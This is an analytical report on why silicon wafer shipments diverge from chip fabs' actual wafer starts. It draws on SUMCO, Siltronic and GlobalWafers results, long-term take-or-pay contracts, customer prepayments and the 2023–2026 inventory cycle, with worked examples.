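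SUMCO's quarterly reports provide another way to estimate deliveries, because they divide the change in operating profit between currency, depreciation, costs and sales. In the second quarter of 2025, a stronger yen held down reported sales, which rose by only ¥0.5 billion, to ¥102.9 billion. A JPMorgan analyst used the profit breakdown to estimate that volume rose by about 4%, and suggested that this was the net result of growth in 300mm wafers and a decline in 200mm. SUMCO's Hashimoto neither confirmed nor disputed the figure.

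The breakdown can also show a fall in volume that higher prices have masked. According to SUMCO's *Q3 2023 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), lower volumes reduced its profit by about ¥24 billion in the first nine months of 2023 compared with a year earlier, while higher prices added ¥18 billion. Sales figures alone would have hidden most of the drop in volume.

### SUMCO's estimates of customer inventory

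Even a perfect count of deliveries wouldn't show how many wafers customers still hold in inventory. SUMCO regularly publishes charts that try to show this. SUMCO's *2024年12月期 決算説明会* (2025), the slides for its annual results, has one chart of all customers' inventory of 300mm wafers and another that separates logic from memory. In November 2023, SUMCO also showed inventory next to demand for two products, epitaxial wafers for logic and polished wafers for memory.

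Hashimoto uses these charts to distinguish wafer inputs, his term for starts, from purchases. In August 2025 he told analysts that inputs were rising solidly but purchases were not, because customers still had inventory. Outsiders can rarely find such a statement about the whole market.

The slides give the source only as "SUMCO estimate" and don't explain the method. SUMCO knows what it has delivered, and its customers may tell it how much they have in stock. But an estimate for the whole market also needs data on other makers' wafers and on customers that buy little or nothing from SUMCO. Hashimoto acknowledged in 2025 that the company lacked "perfect insight" into wafer inputs at makers of NAND, the memory used for long-term storage, and had little visibility into China.

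SUMCO does not explain how it estimates customers' inventory, and the method affects whether errors accumulate. If customers report their stocks directly, a mistake in one quarter need not carry over to the next. But if SUMCO subtracts estimated use from deliveries, small errors build up. Overestimating use by 2% every month would make the inventory estimate too low by 0.24 months of use after a year. SUMCO could correct for this by periodically checking the total with customers, but it does not say whether it does.

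SUMCO also has a commercial interest in what buyers and investors believe about customers' wafer inventories. Customers with large inventories can hold out for lower prices, so SUMCO benefits when buyers think wafers are scarce. By that reasoning, its repeated reports of high inventories in 2023–2025 are fairly credible, because they weakened its bargaining position. However, they also helped SUMCO explain poor results to shareholders by putting much of the blame on customers' inventories.

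In 2026 the incentives are reversed. SUMCO has no plans to restart work on new factories unless wafer prices rise significantly, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). According to the headline of Morningstar's *3436*, an analyst report from November, SUMCO sees supply tightening but prices still too low to justify long-term agreements. A company that wants higher prices has reason to emphasize low inventories and worried customers. Its account may still be accurate, but a verifier should look for confirmation from someone who doesn't sell wafers.

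Other wafer makers' comments are only a partial check, since these companies share the same interest and may be describing something else. In its half-year report for 2026, Siltronic wrote that inventories at logic manufacturers had largely returned to normal, but it meant overall inventories, including finished and part-finished products. It specifically mentioned wafers when discussing memory manufacturers, which it expected to stockpile them moderately as a precaution. Comparing the statement about logic manufacturers with SUMCO's chart for logic would mix finished chips with bare wafers.

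### When deliveries move but fabs do not

Siltronic's sales were weak in the third quarter of 2025 partly because it had planned to move some deliveries into the fourth. Sales rose 24% in the fourth quarter, to about €372 million. Reuters reported that deliveries had also been brought forward into that quarter from early 2026 (Vifflin (2026), in *Chip materials supplier Siltronic warns of challenging 2026, knocking shares*). Sales fell 17.5% in the first quarter of 2026, to €306.5 million.

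Siltronic's sales averaged €326 million over those three quarters, close to the €329 million of the quarter before and the €322 million of the quarter after. World shipments rose by 3.7% in the fourth quarter and fell by 4.7% in the first, a much smaller swing than Siltronic's. An analyst using Siltronic's sales to measure fab activity would have inferred a boom and a slump that probably didn't happen.

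GlobalWafers also had a weak third quarter in 2025, but its deliveries had shifted in the opposite direction. Taiwan News reported that its revenue fell by 9.5%, partly because customers had pulled orders forward into the second quarter and partly because of exchange rates. World shipments fell by only 0.4%. Combining many makers' shipments therefore smooths out some of these shifts, which is a good reason to use SEMI's total rather than any one company's sales to estimate world starts.

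Adding up wafer makers' shipments does not remove timing effects when many companies follow the same financial calendar. According to SUMCO's figures, industry shipments of 300mm wafers rose about 18% from the first quarter of 2025 to the second. Hashimoto attributed most of this to companies whose financial year ends in March. Some customers had cut purchases before the year-end to reduce their inventory and bought more in April, and some wafer makers had timed their shipments to match. He thought real demand had been about the same in both quarters.

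If that also held for wafers of all sizes, SEMI's first-quarter figure of 2,896 MSI would understate demand by 7% and its second-quarter figure of 3,327 MSI would overstate it by 7%, taking their average of 3,112 MSI as demand. SEMI (2026) reported that shipments rose again between the same two quarters of 2026, by 9.1%. That is consistent with a regular year-end effect, though growth in AI demand probably contributed too.

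A drop in one month's wafer deliveries can mean that customers delayed orders or that they cut production. SUMCO's customers bought fewer wafers in both March and September 2023. SUMCO's Hashimoto said the missing March orders moved to April, and that the customer was looking at the average of the two months. In September, customers placed no orders to make up the difference because they were cutting production. Monthly delivery records would have shown a drop both times, and only deliveries in the following months or the customers' own production records could have shown which drop was a delay and which was a cut.

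Transport adds a smaller uncertainty. SUMCO's sales in the second quarter of 2025 slightly exceeded its plan, and Hashimoto attributed this to when sea freight arrived. A wafer can therefore leave the maker in one quarter and be counted in the maker's sales in the next.

Accidents can reduce deliveries while demand is rising. On 20 July 2026 a machine caught fire in a cleanroom at GlobalWafers' plant in Novara, Italy. The company stopped the 200mm line and arranged for its other plants to take over production, according to CNA's *環球晶：義大利Novara廠火災 啟動產能調度因應* (2026). The 300mm line was unaffected, according to DIGITIMES's *環球晶義大利8吋廠失火 啟動全球產能調度、12吋營運不受影響* (2026). Lovisolo's *Dopo l'incendio nello stabilimento di Novara, la Memc richiede cassa integrazione* (2026) reported that the 200mm departments would stay closed until September, with knock-on effects at a sister plant in Merano. GlobalWafers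 announced a partial restart on 14 September, slightly ahead of schedule, according to Chen's *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production* (2026).

GlobalWafers had expected revenue to grow in the third quarter but warned that the fire might limit growth. Revenue instead fell 2.3% to NT$14.87 billion, and the company reported disruption to its shipments and product mix. Worldwide wafer shipments rose 5.1% in the same quarter, according to Evertiq. Customers that had relied on Novara could use up their stocks or buy elsewhere, so the fall in GlobalWafers' revenue is not evidence that those customers started fewer wafers. The direct effect on AI chips was probably small because the 300mm line kept running.

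### Wafer makers' own inventory

Wafer makers also keep stocks, so the number of wafers they produce in a quarter can differ from the number they deliver:

Deliveries = output − increase in the maker's own inventory

In late 2023 SUMCO expected its sales to stay level from the third quarter to the fourth, but it cut production sharply and shipped from inventory. It also carried out maintenance at its three ingot plants and its main 300mm plant. An estimate of deliveries based on factory activity would therefore have been too low.

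In 2025, by contrast, Siltronic built up inventory for deliveries it had moved into the fourth quarter. Its cash flow statement shows that it put €13.7 million into additional inventory in the third quarter, equal to 4.5% of its cost of sales. If all of this was finished wafers, Siltronic produced about 4.5% more than it delivered. The figure may be lower, since some of the money could have gone into raw materials.

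The value of a maker's inventory is a poor measure of how many wafers it could deliver at short notice. At the end of 2024, SUMCO held ¥54.7 billion of finished and part-finished products and ¥178.5 billion of raw materials and supplies. Counting all of this inventory as wafers would overstate its wafer stock more than fourfold, even if unfinished wafers are included in that stock.

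## How do take-or-pay contracts and prepayments separate deliveries from use?

Chip makers buy many of their wafers under long-term agreements (LTAs), which fix volumes, and usually prices, for several years. A chip maker that signed one during the 2021 shortage chose its volumes for 2023 and 2024 before it knew how many chips it would sell. When sales fell short, it could cut its wafer starts within weeks, but the contract still obliged it to take the wafers.

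### Why wafer makers wanted long contracts

A wafer plant costs a great deal and earns nothing for years. Siltronic decided in July 2021 to build a second 300mm wafer plant in Singapore. The plant began operating at the start of 2024, and in 2025 many customers were still qualifying it, or testing and approving its wafers for their own production. Siltronic's capital spending in 2022 and 2023 totaled €2.39 billion, 1.7 times its 2021 sales. Siltronic says it funded the plant with its own funds, loans and prepayments, the cash that customers pay in advance for later deliveries.

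Wafer makers had reason to be cautious about expanding, because their industry's revenue had fallen by 40% between 2007 and 2016 while the area they shipped grew. They had also seen customers lose interest in long contracts before. In 2017 GlobalWafers signed a multi-year contract for supply after 2020 (Shen, *GlobalWafers inks deal with client for supply beyond 2020, says report*). By late 2019 chip makers were more reluctant to sign long contracts, especially for wafers of 200mm and below, according to Huang and Shen in *Silicon wafer makers see chipmakers reluctant to strike LTA contracts*. In 2020 Siltronic was paying back prepayments from earlier contracts (Siltronic, 2021).

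The shortage gave wafer makers more bargaining power. Taipei Times (2021) reported that GlobalWafers had secured more than NT$100 billion of orders under LTAs by August 2021, over a year and a half of sales at its 2025 level. It usually asked customers to prepay 20% to 30% of an order, and it had received about NT$19 billion by the end of June. Some customers signed for three to five years and some for eight, according to SemiMedia's *GlobalWafers* (2021). In early 2022, SUMCO said customers had booked all its 300mm capacity through 2026 (Chen and Shen, in *Silicon wafer suppliers continue to enjoy LTA pull-ins*). DIGITIMES reported that GlobalWafers was still signing contracts that May for supply through 2025.

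### The usual terms

Wafer LTAs normally run for three to eight years and set quantities for each year, according to the research firm TrendForce. An annual quantity doesn't fix when deliveries happen within the year. A customer committed to 1.2 million wafers a year could take delivery of 250,000 in the first quarter and 350,000 in the second and still be on schedule, even if it started 300,000 in each quarter.

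Siltronic says its agreements with various customers set "minimum purchase quantities and prices or price ranges". A minimum affects deliveries mainly in a slump. A busy fab needs more than the minimum and orders what it uses, so its deliveries follow its starts fairly well. When the fab's needs drop below the minimum, deliveries stay at the minimum while starts keep falling. Shipment figures are therefore likely to miss part of a downturn at first.

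In November 2023, SUMCO's Hashimoto said that some of the company's LTAs raised the price every year and others fixed it for five years (SUMCO).

A take-or-pay clause requires the buyer to pay for the agreed volume whether or not it takes delivery. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes in *Long term contracting in semiconductor markets* that long-term supply agreements for chips and fab capacity generally include "some kind of take-or-pay or prepayment obligation". Under a take-or-pay clause, a buyer with spare storage has little reason to refuse wafers it doesn't need yet, because it must pay for them anyway.

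Squire Patton Boggs also says that a contract may let the buyer reduce its volume in one year but require it to make up the difference later. A contract may also set liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance that the supplier owes if it fails to deliver, or the buyer owes if it fails to take what it reserved. The firm adds that in memory chip shortages, buyers who kept ordering through the previous slump have often received priority. If wafer makers treat their customers the same way, a fab has another reason to keep accepting wafers in a slump.

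These clauses come from contracts for chips and chip-making capacity, and wafer makers may use different ones. Squire Patton Boggs says that key terms in the industry are "closely guarded and rarely made public". Siltronic says that its customers must buy wafers over several years and that prepayments back up this obligation, but not whether a customer that takes fewer than agreed must pay full price for the rest. Wafer makers often announce how long their contracts run and sometimes their total value, but outsiders rarely learn an individual customer's volumes, delivery dates or penalties.

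If a customer pays for wafers without taking them, an estimate of deliveries based on the wafer maker's revenue would include wafers that were never delivered.

### A prepayment in the accounts

Suppose a chip maker agrees to buy 100,000 wafers of 300mm a month for five years at $100 each, close to the industry's average price in 2025. The contract covers 6 million wafers and is worth $600 million. The chip maker prepays 25%, or $150 million, and the wafer maker credits $25 of this against the price of each wafer it delivers.

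| Event | Cash to the wafer maker | Wafer maker's revenue | Prepayment still owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer prepays | $150 million | none | $150 million |
| A month's delivery of 100,000 wafers | $7.5 million | $10 million | $2.5 million less |
| Whole first year of deliveries | $90 million | $120 million | $120 million at year-end |
| All five years of deliveries | $450 million | $600 million | none at the end |

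The wafer maker first records the prepayment as a liability because it owes the customer wafers or money. With each delivery, it reduces the liability and records revenue.

Neither the payment nor the reduction in the liability shows when the fab starts a wafer. The payment can come years earlier, because it may help fund a plant that has not been built. The liability falls when the supplier transfers wafers to the chip maker. If the fab starts 70,000 of the 100,000 wafers it receives each month and stores the rest, every figure in the table stays the same. The chip maker's accounts include the unused wafers in its inventory of materials, but chip makers seldom publish a separate figure for bare wafers.

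Siltronic's arrangement differs slightly from the example. The company says it must refund the prepayments depending on customers' purchases, and that "the repayment is linked to deliveries or revenue". If the repayment is linked to revenue, a price change could alter it even if the number of wafers stayed the same.

### Siltronic's and GlobalWafers' prepayments

Siltronic splits its customer prepayments into those it expects to settle through deliveries within a year and those it expects to settle later. The figures come from its annual report, first-quarter release (Siltronic (2026)) and half-year report.

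| Date | Within a year (€ million) | Later (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 57.3 | 508.6 | 565.9 |
| End of 2025 | 9.5 | 506.5 | 516.0 |
| March 2026 | 32.5 | 482.5 | 515.0 |
| June 2026 | 34.8 | 480.6 | 515.4 |

The long-term part of Siltronic's customer prepayments fell from €506.5 million at the end of 2025 to €482.5 million in March 2026, but the total fell by only €1 million. Almost all of the €24 million change was reclassification, as repayments that had been due in more than a year became due within a year. The drop therefore doesn't mean that Siltronic worked off €24 million of prepayments by delivering wafers.

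The total also stayed level through June, although Siltronic sold significantly more wafer area in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The published cash flow is a net figure, so new prepayments may have offset repayments. Some customers may also have bought wafers without prepaying.

Siltronic's prepayment balance fell by €49.9 million in 2025, but net repayments were only €25.9 million. Exchange rates could explain the rest. The dollar lost about 11% against the euro between the two year-ends, so a balance held entirely in dollars would have shrunk by €63 million even with no deliveries. The balance is therefore not a reliable measure of deliveries, let alone of wafer starts.

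The repayment schedule is also uneven and evidently does not follow Siltronic's total deliveries. At the end of 2025, the company expected to settle less than 2% of its prepayments over the following year, while selling well over €1 billion of wafers.

GlobalWafers had received its NT$19 billion in prepayments by June 2021. Its prepayment balance was NT$23.5 billion in March 2026, down 5.5% from the previous quarter as it fulfilled its contracts, according to Quartr's *GlobalWafers (6488) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The balance was still higher than the amount received by June 2021, despite more than four years of deliveries, which suggests that new prepayments since then had exceeded the amount used up by deliveries.

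GlobalWafers' prepayment balance fell by about NT$1.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If each delivery releases 20% to 30% of its value from that balance, the company delivered wafers worth roughly NT$4.6–6.8 billion under prepaid contracts, or 33–49% of its revenue for the quarter. *웨이퍼 3사(SUMCO, Shin-Etsu, GlobalWafers) LTA 만기 및 가격 협상 타임라인*, an anonymous Korean compilation, reports that the company's chair, Hsu, said in 2025 that LTAs made up more than half of first-half revenue. The two figures are compatible, since some LTAs may have no prepayment and new prepayments would have hidden part of the release. A change in the balance may therefore give a very rough idea of GlobalWafers' contract deliveries when little new money is coming in.

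At the end of 2025, customer prepayments at both companies equalled roughly 40% of a year's sales. That gives customers a strong reason to keep to their contracts, or at least to renegotiate them rather than walk away.

### How the contracts worked in the slump

By November 2023 many of SUMCO's customers had cut production, and some had no room for more wafers. Hashimoto told analysts that LTAs covered all of SUMCO's 300mm wafers to 2026. He seems to have meant only the parent company, because he also said that its Taiwanese subsidiary, Formosa Sumco Technology, sold some wafers on the spot market, at current prices and without a long contract.

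Hashimoto said that SUMCO could not make customers take wafers they could neither use nor store, and that it had agreed to defer deliveries "without changing the overall contract volume". Terms varied between customers. He refused to lower prices because SUMCO would then miss its target return on its new plants, and he expected customers whose contracts included price increases for 2024 to pay them.

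Customers asked to defer deliveries after their storerooms had filled up, so deliveries had already exceeded use for some time. Once a deferral began, deliveries moved closer to starts, but customers still held the stored wafers. Their wafer inventories were at record levels when Hashimoto spoke.

The slump was hard to predict from prices. Spot prices had fallen less than in earlier downturns, and Hashimoto explained that the spot market had almost disappeared because nearly all customers were already under contract. Fabs with too many wafers would not have bought more at any price. An analyst who took steady contract prices as a sign of healthy demand in 2023 would have been badly wrong.

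Siltronic's contracts seem to have protected its prices better than its volumes. Its average selling prices stayed stable in 2023 despite weak demand, which Siltronic's *Annual Report 2023* links partly to its high proportion of long-term agreements. But its sales fell by 16%, from €1,805 million to €1,514 million. Since prices were stable, most of that fall must have come from smaller deliveries, even after allowing a few percentage points for exchange rates. World shipments fell by 14% in the same year. The published figures don't show whether Siltronic's customers had been buying well above their minimum quantities in 2022 or Siltronic let them take less than the minimum for a while, as SUMCO did.

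If LTAs made up only a little more than half of its revenue, GlobalWafers depended on them less than SUMCO did. Its customers without LTAs could order less. There is less public evidence of how it treated customers who had signed LTAs. Yoon, writing for SEMI, describes leading wafer suppliers renegotiating their LTAs while also managing short-term contracts. A contract's original volumes therefore don't reliably predict what a wafer maker will deliver in a given year, even if both sides eventually honour the total.

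### What storing and deferring do to an estimate

Suppose a fab has a contract for 100,000 wafers a month and uses none for tests. Demand for its chips drops and it starts only 70,000 wafers a month, but it still takes delivery of all 100,000. Its stock grows by 30,000 a month, so after a year it holds 360,000 extra wafers. That is about five months' use at 70,000 a month, and would have cost roughly $35 million at 2025's average price.

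In the second year demand recovers and the fab starts 100,000 wafers a month. It takes delivery of only 70,000 a month so that it can use up its stock, and the wafer maker agrees to move the other 30,000 a month to the end of the contract. The extra stock is gone after 12 months.

An estimate of starts based on deliveries would be 43% too high in the first year and 30% too low in the second. It would also show starts falling, because deliveries fell by 30%, when starts actually rose by 43%.

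Deferring deliveries earlier would have changed the estimate but not the number of chips. The next table shows four arrangements for the same fab, which in each case starts 70,000 wafers a month in the first year and 100,000 in the second. Deliveries are monthly averages.

| What the fab takes | Year 1 deliveries | Error in estimated starts | Extra stock after year 1 | Year 2 deliveries | Error in estimated starts |
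|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in year 1, then less | 100,000 | +43% | 360,000 | 70,000 | −30% |
| Everything for six months, then only what it uses until year 2 | 85,000 | +21% | 180,000 | 85,000 | −15% |
| Only what it uses | 70,000 | 0 | none | 100,000 | 0 |
| Only what it uses in year 1, then the missed wafers as well | 70,000 | 0 | none | 130,000 | +30% |

The second row is probably closest to what happened at SUMCO's customers with full storerooms. A fab with space for 180,000 extra wafers would fill it in six months and then ask for a deferral. From the seventh month, its deliveries would match its starts, so comparing the two figures would not reveal the extra stock, which would be enough for two and a half months.

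In the last row, the wafer maker requires the fab to take the deferred wafers in the second year. The fab then receives 360,000 more wafers than it starts, and ends that year with the stock it avoided in the first. Deferring deliveries can therefore move the error into a later year, when the slump is over and analysts may no longer be looking for it.

In the first three rows, the fab takes delivery of 2.04 million wafers over the two years and starts the same number, so a two-year average would be correct. In the last row, the two-year estimate is still 18% too high because the fab has the extra wafers in stock at the end.

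Under a take-or-pay clause, a fab may pay for wafers it doesn't accept. If it pays for 100,000 wafers a month in the first year but accepts only 70,000, a count of deliveries gives the right answer, but an estimate based on the wafer maker's revenue would be 43% too high.

### The contracts of 2026

Customers became interested in long contracts again in 2026 as AI demand filled the 300mm plants. GlobalWafers said in August that a new round of LTA talks had begun (Chen, 2026, *GlobalWafers says AI demand is lifting utilization*). Siltronic also reported growing interest in medium- and long-term volumes, but said it was being selective because prices did not yet justify a larger expansion.

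In 2021 wafer makers used the shortage to sign as many customers as they could, but in 2026 they have been more inclined to wait for better prices. According to the headline of a November analyst note listed in Morningstar's *6488*, wafer producers see tighter supply but "rule out imminent long-term agreements".

They may not have to wait long. 金融界's *半导体12英寸硅片长约“涨声”起 部分涨幅或超50%* (2026) cites an industry survey by a Taiwanese newspaper, in which new 300mm contract prices were expected to rise 15–25% for epitaxial wafers and 40% or more for polished ones. Analysts expected spot prices to overtake existing contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2026. Sellers benefit from talk of higher prices, so the actual increases may be smaller than these forecasts.

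Even the expectation of a price increase can separate deliveries from use. A chip maker whose contract ends in December 2026 has a reason to take as many wafers as it can at the old price, including any it deferred in the slump. If many did so, shipments would rise at the end of 2026 and drop in early 2027 while starts stayed level.

The largest known agreement of the new round is between GlobalWafers and Micron, an American maker of memory chips, including HBM. On 9 July 2026, GlobalWafers announced a "mutual intent" to cooperate on a ten-year LTA, with $500 million of "strategic financing support" from Micron for GlobalWafers' American operations (GlobalWafers, 2026). The announcement left the details to later agreements. *Micron's 10-year deal with GlobalWafers signals tighter 12-inch supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that the LTA would be the longest in GlobalWafers' history and potentially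 the largest. By mid-August, Quartr described a record ten-year LTA as signed.

GlobalWafers did not give a volume in its announcement or specify whether the $500 million is a prepayment, a loan or an investment, so the sum is a poor basis for estimating volume. If it were an ordinary prepayment of 20–30%, the contract would be worth $1.7–2.5 billion, or about 145,000 to 215,000 wafers a month for ten years at 2025's average price. Higher contract prices would reduce the number of wafers, and a loan would have no fixed relation to it.

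GlobalWafers expects its prepayments to grow from 2027, according to Quartr. That growth would show that customers are paying in advance to secure wafers, some of which may not reach a fab until the 2030s.

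## What happened to wafer inventories in the glut of 2023 and 2024?

The long contracts of 2021 and 2022 committed many chip makers to more wafers than they ended up needing. Their stocks of bare wafers grew until late 2023, shrank in the first half of 2024 and were growing again by the end of that year. Deliveries therefore overstated wafer starts in some quarters and understated them in others. Most of the public evidence comes from remarks by SUMCO's chairman, Hashimoto, at the company's quarterly briefings.

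### Buying ahead in the shortage

World shipments grew by 14% in 2021 and 4% in 2022. At SUMCO's briefing in November 2023, Hashimoto told analysts that customers had bought too many wafers every year from 2020 to 2022. For a while in 2021 and 2022, he had thought that wafer demand might be breaking away from its long-term trend. SUMCO knew exactly what it was delivering and still mistook some stockpiling for real demand, so an outsider with only the shipment figures would have had little chance of telling the two apart.

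Some of the stockpiling was probably deliberate. In SUMCO's *Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), a Morgan Stanley analyst said customers had previously held enough wafers for two weeks to one month, and Hashimoto replied that they now seemed to be aiming for about two months. In SUMCO's *Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), another analyst put the whole 300mm market at 6.4 million wafers a month in early 2024 and 7.6 million by the autumn. At those rates, raising every customer's stock by one month's use would take about 7 million wafers.

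### The estimate of 10 million surplus wafers

In November 2023 Hashimoto put the excess purchases at "probably around 10 million wafers". He based this on a SUMCO chart comparing wafer demand with world GDP at purchasing power parity (adjusted for price differences between countries), not on a count of customers' inventories. Wafer demand and GDP had moved closely together until 2022. Hashimoto treated the GDP line as normal demand and counted purchases above it as excess.

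He did not give the diameter of the wafers, but they were almost certainly 300mm. SUMCO's finance chief discussed the same slide in terms of 300mm wafers at that briefing. When SUMCO showed an updated version the following August, an analyst called it the outlook for 300mm demand (SUMCO's *Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024)). The area is then:

10 million × 109.6 square inches = about 1,100 MSI

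That is 2.7% of the area wafer makers shipped in 2020–2022, or 1.3 to 1.6 months of 300mm deliveries at 2024 rates.

The method is weak because it estimates the excess as a small difference between two large numbers. At 7–8 million wafers a month, customers would have bought 250–290 million 300mm wafers over the three years. Moving the trend line by 1% would change the excess by more than 2.5 million wafers, a quarter of the estimate. Nobody can say to within 1% how many wafers the world should have bought during a pandemic, when people were buying extra computers and working from home.

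The estimate also doesn't distinguish between wafers that fabs stored and wafers that they made into chips that went unsold. By late 2023 memory makers had large stocks of finished chips. The wafers in those chips were excess purchases by Hashimoto's measure, but fabs had started them, so they caused no gap between deliveries and starts. The surplus of unused wafers could have been well below 10 million for this reason alone.

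In August 2024 Hashimoto still assumed that demand would return to the trend line. By that November he could not tell whether the relationship had broken down, according to SUMCO (2024), and in February 2025 the company left the slide out of its presentation. He gave the missing data on Chinese wafers as one explanation. He put sales by Chinese wafer makers at around 1 million wafers a month, about half of them test wafers. Over a year, those sales add up to more than the surplus he had read off the chart.

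SUMCO's remarks on inventory provide a rough check on the size of the surplus. If customers had previously held half a month to a month of supply, another 10 million wafers would have raised that to about two months or slightly more. In May 2024 Hashimoto said that some customers had three months or more, and some close to six. The estimate of 10 million therefore seems to be the right order of magnitude, though 5 million or 15 million would fit these remarks nearly as well.

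Hashimoto thought one could argue that customers would work off the surplus within 2023, although he expected some effect to last into 2024. To work it off in 2023, fabs would have had to start about 10 million more wafers than they received. But for most of that year they received more than they started.

### 2023: starts fall further than deliveries

Memory makers were in the worst position because they produce chips in advance for sales they expect to make. Foundries make logic chips to order, so they learn of a drop in demand when their customers order less. When people bought fewer phones and computers, memory makers were left with unsold chips, and they reduced their stocks by cutting production.

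Hashimoto said that by November 2023 every memory maker had cut production significantly, but he gave no percentages. He showed analysts a chart of polished wafers for memory, in which demand was falling sharply while customers' inventory rose steeply, a combination he called "quite rare". Deliveries to memory makers were also falling, but their stocks were still rising, so starts must have fallen further. For example, if a memory maker cut its starts by 25% and its deliveries fell by only 15%, an estimate of its starts based on deliveries would be 13% too high. The maker's stock would grow each month by 10% of its former monthly starts.

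Logic makers' inventory of epitaxial wafers was also at a record high, but their demand was declining only gradually. Hashimoto said that the correction in logic had not really begun until the third quarter. Production of the most advanced logic chips had not dropped much.

Wafer deliveries were slow to reflect the downturn. Hashimoto described the wafer market as relatively solid in the first half of 2023 and said the sharp fall came in the second half. Long-term contracts probably explain much of the delay for 300mm wafers. SUMCO sold few 200mm wafers under such contracts, and by November the 200mm market was about 25% below its peak, although weak demand for consumer electronics had also hit 200mm fabs especially hard.

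Memory prices were also a misleading guide to fab activity. A Bank of America analyst said the memory market seemed to have bottomed out, which suggested a recovery. Hashimoto answered that prices had risen slightly because memory makers had cut production so much.

### The drop in inventory in September 2023

SUMCO's chart of customer inventory showed a fall in September 2023. Hashimoto told analysts that inventory fell because some customers had suspended their orders that month, not because a recovery had started. He said the underlying trend was unchanged and stocks were still very high.

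For example, a hypothetical fab has cut its starts to 70,000 wafers a month but is still receiving 85,000. At the end of August it has 300,000 wafers in stock. In September it suspends most of its orders and receives only 20,000.

| Month | Deliveries | Starts | Stock at end of month | Error in starts estimated from deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 85,000 | 70,000 | 285,000 | +21% |
| August | 85,000 | 70,000 | 300,000 | +21% |
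| September | 20,000 | 70,000 | 250,000 | −71% |

The stock falls by a sixth because the fab has stopped accepting wafers, although it is no busier than before. An analyst might conclude from the stock alone that the fab was using wafers faster, or from the deliveries alone that it had nearly shut down.

Even the quarterly totals are misleading. Deliveries from July to September add up to 190,000 wafers, 10% fewer than the 210,000 the fab started, although the fab received too many wafers in two of the three months.

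Hashimoto expected inventory to level off after September and decline slowly in 2024, because customers were now cutting purchases as well as production.

### 2024: fabs use up stored wafers

Wafer makers are among the last to benefit when the chip market recovers. A memory maker first sells the finished chips it has in stock. It then starts more wafers, taking many of them from its stock of bare wafers, and increases its purchases only when that stock has fallen to the level it wants. While it draws down that stock, wafer starts rise but deliveries stay low.

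The industry had reached this stage by early 2024. World shipments in the first quarter were the lowest of the whole downturn, and deliveries of 300mm wafers fell 5% from the previous quarter. In May, Hashimoto said that demand for 300mm wafers had bottomed out but that customers were "producing from wafer inventory", so the improvement had not yet reached wafer makers. In August he reported that inventories were at last showing a relatively solid decline. Because fabs were using up stored wafers, an estimate of starts based on deliveries would now be too low.

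In November 2024 he described the same pattern at fabs that make older types of chip. Wafer starts appeared to be rising, but purchases had been slow to recover because customers were using wafers from stock. Across the whole market, however, the decline in inventory had paused. An analyst at SMBC Nikko noted that SUMCO's chart showed about the same inventory at the end of September as at the end of June. Total inventory can hold steady while some customers draw down their stocks if others are adding to theirs. Total deliveries in that quarter were therefore probably close to total use, even though the two differed at many individual fabs.

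Deliveries recovered faster than wafer starts because fabs stopped drawing down their stocks. Deliveries of 300mm wafers rose by 19% between the first and third quarters, from 6.4 million to 7.6 million a month. If fabs drew 400,000 wafers a month from stock in the first quarter and had no net drawdown in the third, their use would have risen by only 12%, from 6.8 million to 7.6 million a month. The other seven percentage points of growth in deliveries would have come from fabs switching from stored wafers to new purchases.

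By February 2025 inventories were rising again for both logic and memory. NAND makers were in another correction. Fabs making older logic chips had too little work but were still receiving wafers under contract, even after delaying some deliveries. SUMCO had by then extended some of those contracts to 2028. Deliveries therefore clearly understated wafer starts for only about half a year before the error disappeared and deliveries then began to overstate starts.

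Sales of finished chips would have been no better a guide to wafer starts in 2024. Their value reached record levels that year, even though wafer makers shipped 2.7% less silicon by area. Hashimoto attributed the record sales to AI chips, which he said sold for 10 to 20 times as much as conventional ones.

### Leading-edge and older chips

Wafer inventories differed widely between fabs, which the averages don't show. In August 2024 Hashimoto said customers had almost no inventory of the 300mm wafers used mainly for AI, and their leading-edge lines were running at full capacity. SUMCO counts logic chips of the 7nm generation and finer as leading-edge (smaller numbers mean newer technology). Lines for older logic, such as 28nm, were running at 70–80% of capacity, and their storerooms were still full.

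Among memory chip makers, those producing DRAM (the working memory of computers and the type of chip stacked in HBM) were using all their capacity by August 2024. NAND makers were not, and in November their wafer inventories were still higher than those of DRAM makers.

Shipments matched wafer starts most closely at leading-edge logic fabs, which had almost no stored wafers to draw on. But wafers for AI made up less than 20% of total volume in 2024, according to Hashimoto. The world total depended far more on fabs whose stocks were large and changing.

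Spare wafers at older fabs did little to relieve the shortage at leading-edge fabs, because the newest chips need wafers that meet stricter specifications. SUMCO let some customers exchange the older types of wafer in their contracts for leading-edge ones. This helped companies that made both kinds of chip, but not those that made only older chips.

These differences made the forecasts wrong. In November 2023 Hashimoto expected logic to recover from around the middle of 2024 and memory makers to resume buying wafers only towards the end of that year. Memory inventories began to fall sooner than he expected, while those for older logic chips stayed high for years. In May 2024 he thought wafer demand could grow by 17–18% in 2025 if inventories returned to normal, but world shipments of all sizes grew by only 5.8%. SUMCO probably knows more about its customers' inventories than any outsider,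 yet it misjudged how quickly they would fall.

### 2025: a slow decline

By August 2025 starts were again rising faster than purchases, according to Hashimoto. Two months later WKZO, an American radio station's news site, reported that Siltronic and other suppliers were in a slump partly because customers were reducing inventories more slowly than expected. Deliveries were probably below starts again, but by less than in early 2024, since stocks were falling slowly.

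According to Alpha Spread's summary of SUMCO's third-quarter briefing, the company expected high inventories at makers of older logic chips to delay a meaningful recovery until at least 2027. Japan IR's *Sumco Corporation*, a summary of the company's annual results, gives a similar outlook for early 2026, with demand growing for advanced logic and DRAM while customers for less advanced 300mm wafers continued to adjust their stocks. The investment blog Semicon Alpha described total customer inventory as persistently high in 2026, but levelling off in memory and improving rapidly for wafers used in high-end DRAM.

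### 2026: memory makers rebuild their stocks

By the middle of 2026, memory makers' inventories had returned to normal, according to Siltronic's half-year report. The company expected them to rebuild their wafer stocks moderately as a precaution, because demand for memory was so strong. It made a similar judgement about logic makers, but that included finished chips as well as wafers, so older logic fabs may still have had surplus wafers. Makers of power chips, which control electric current in cars and industrial equipment, still had too much inventory, despite the first signs of improvement.

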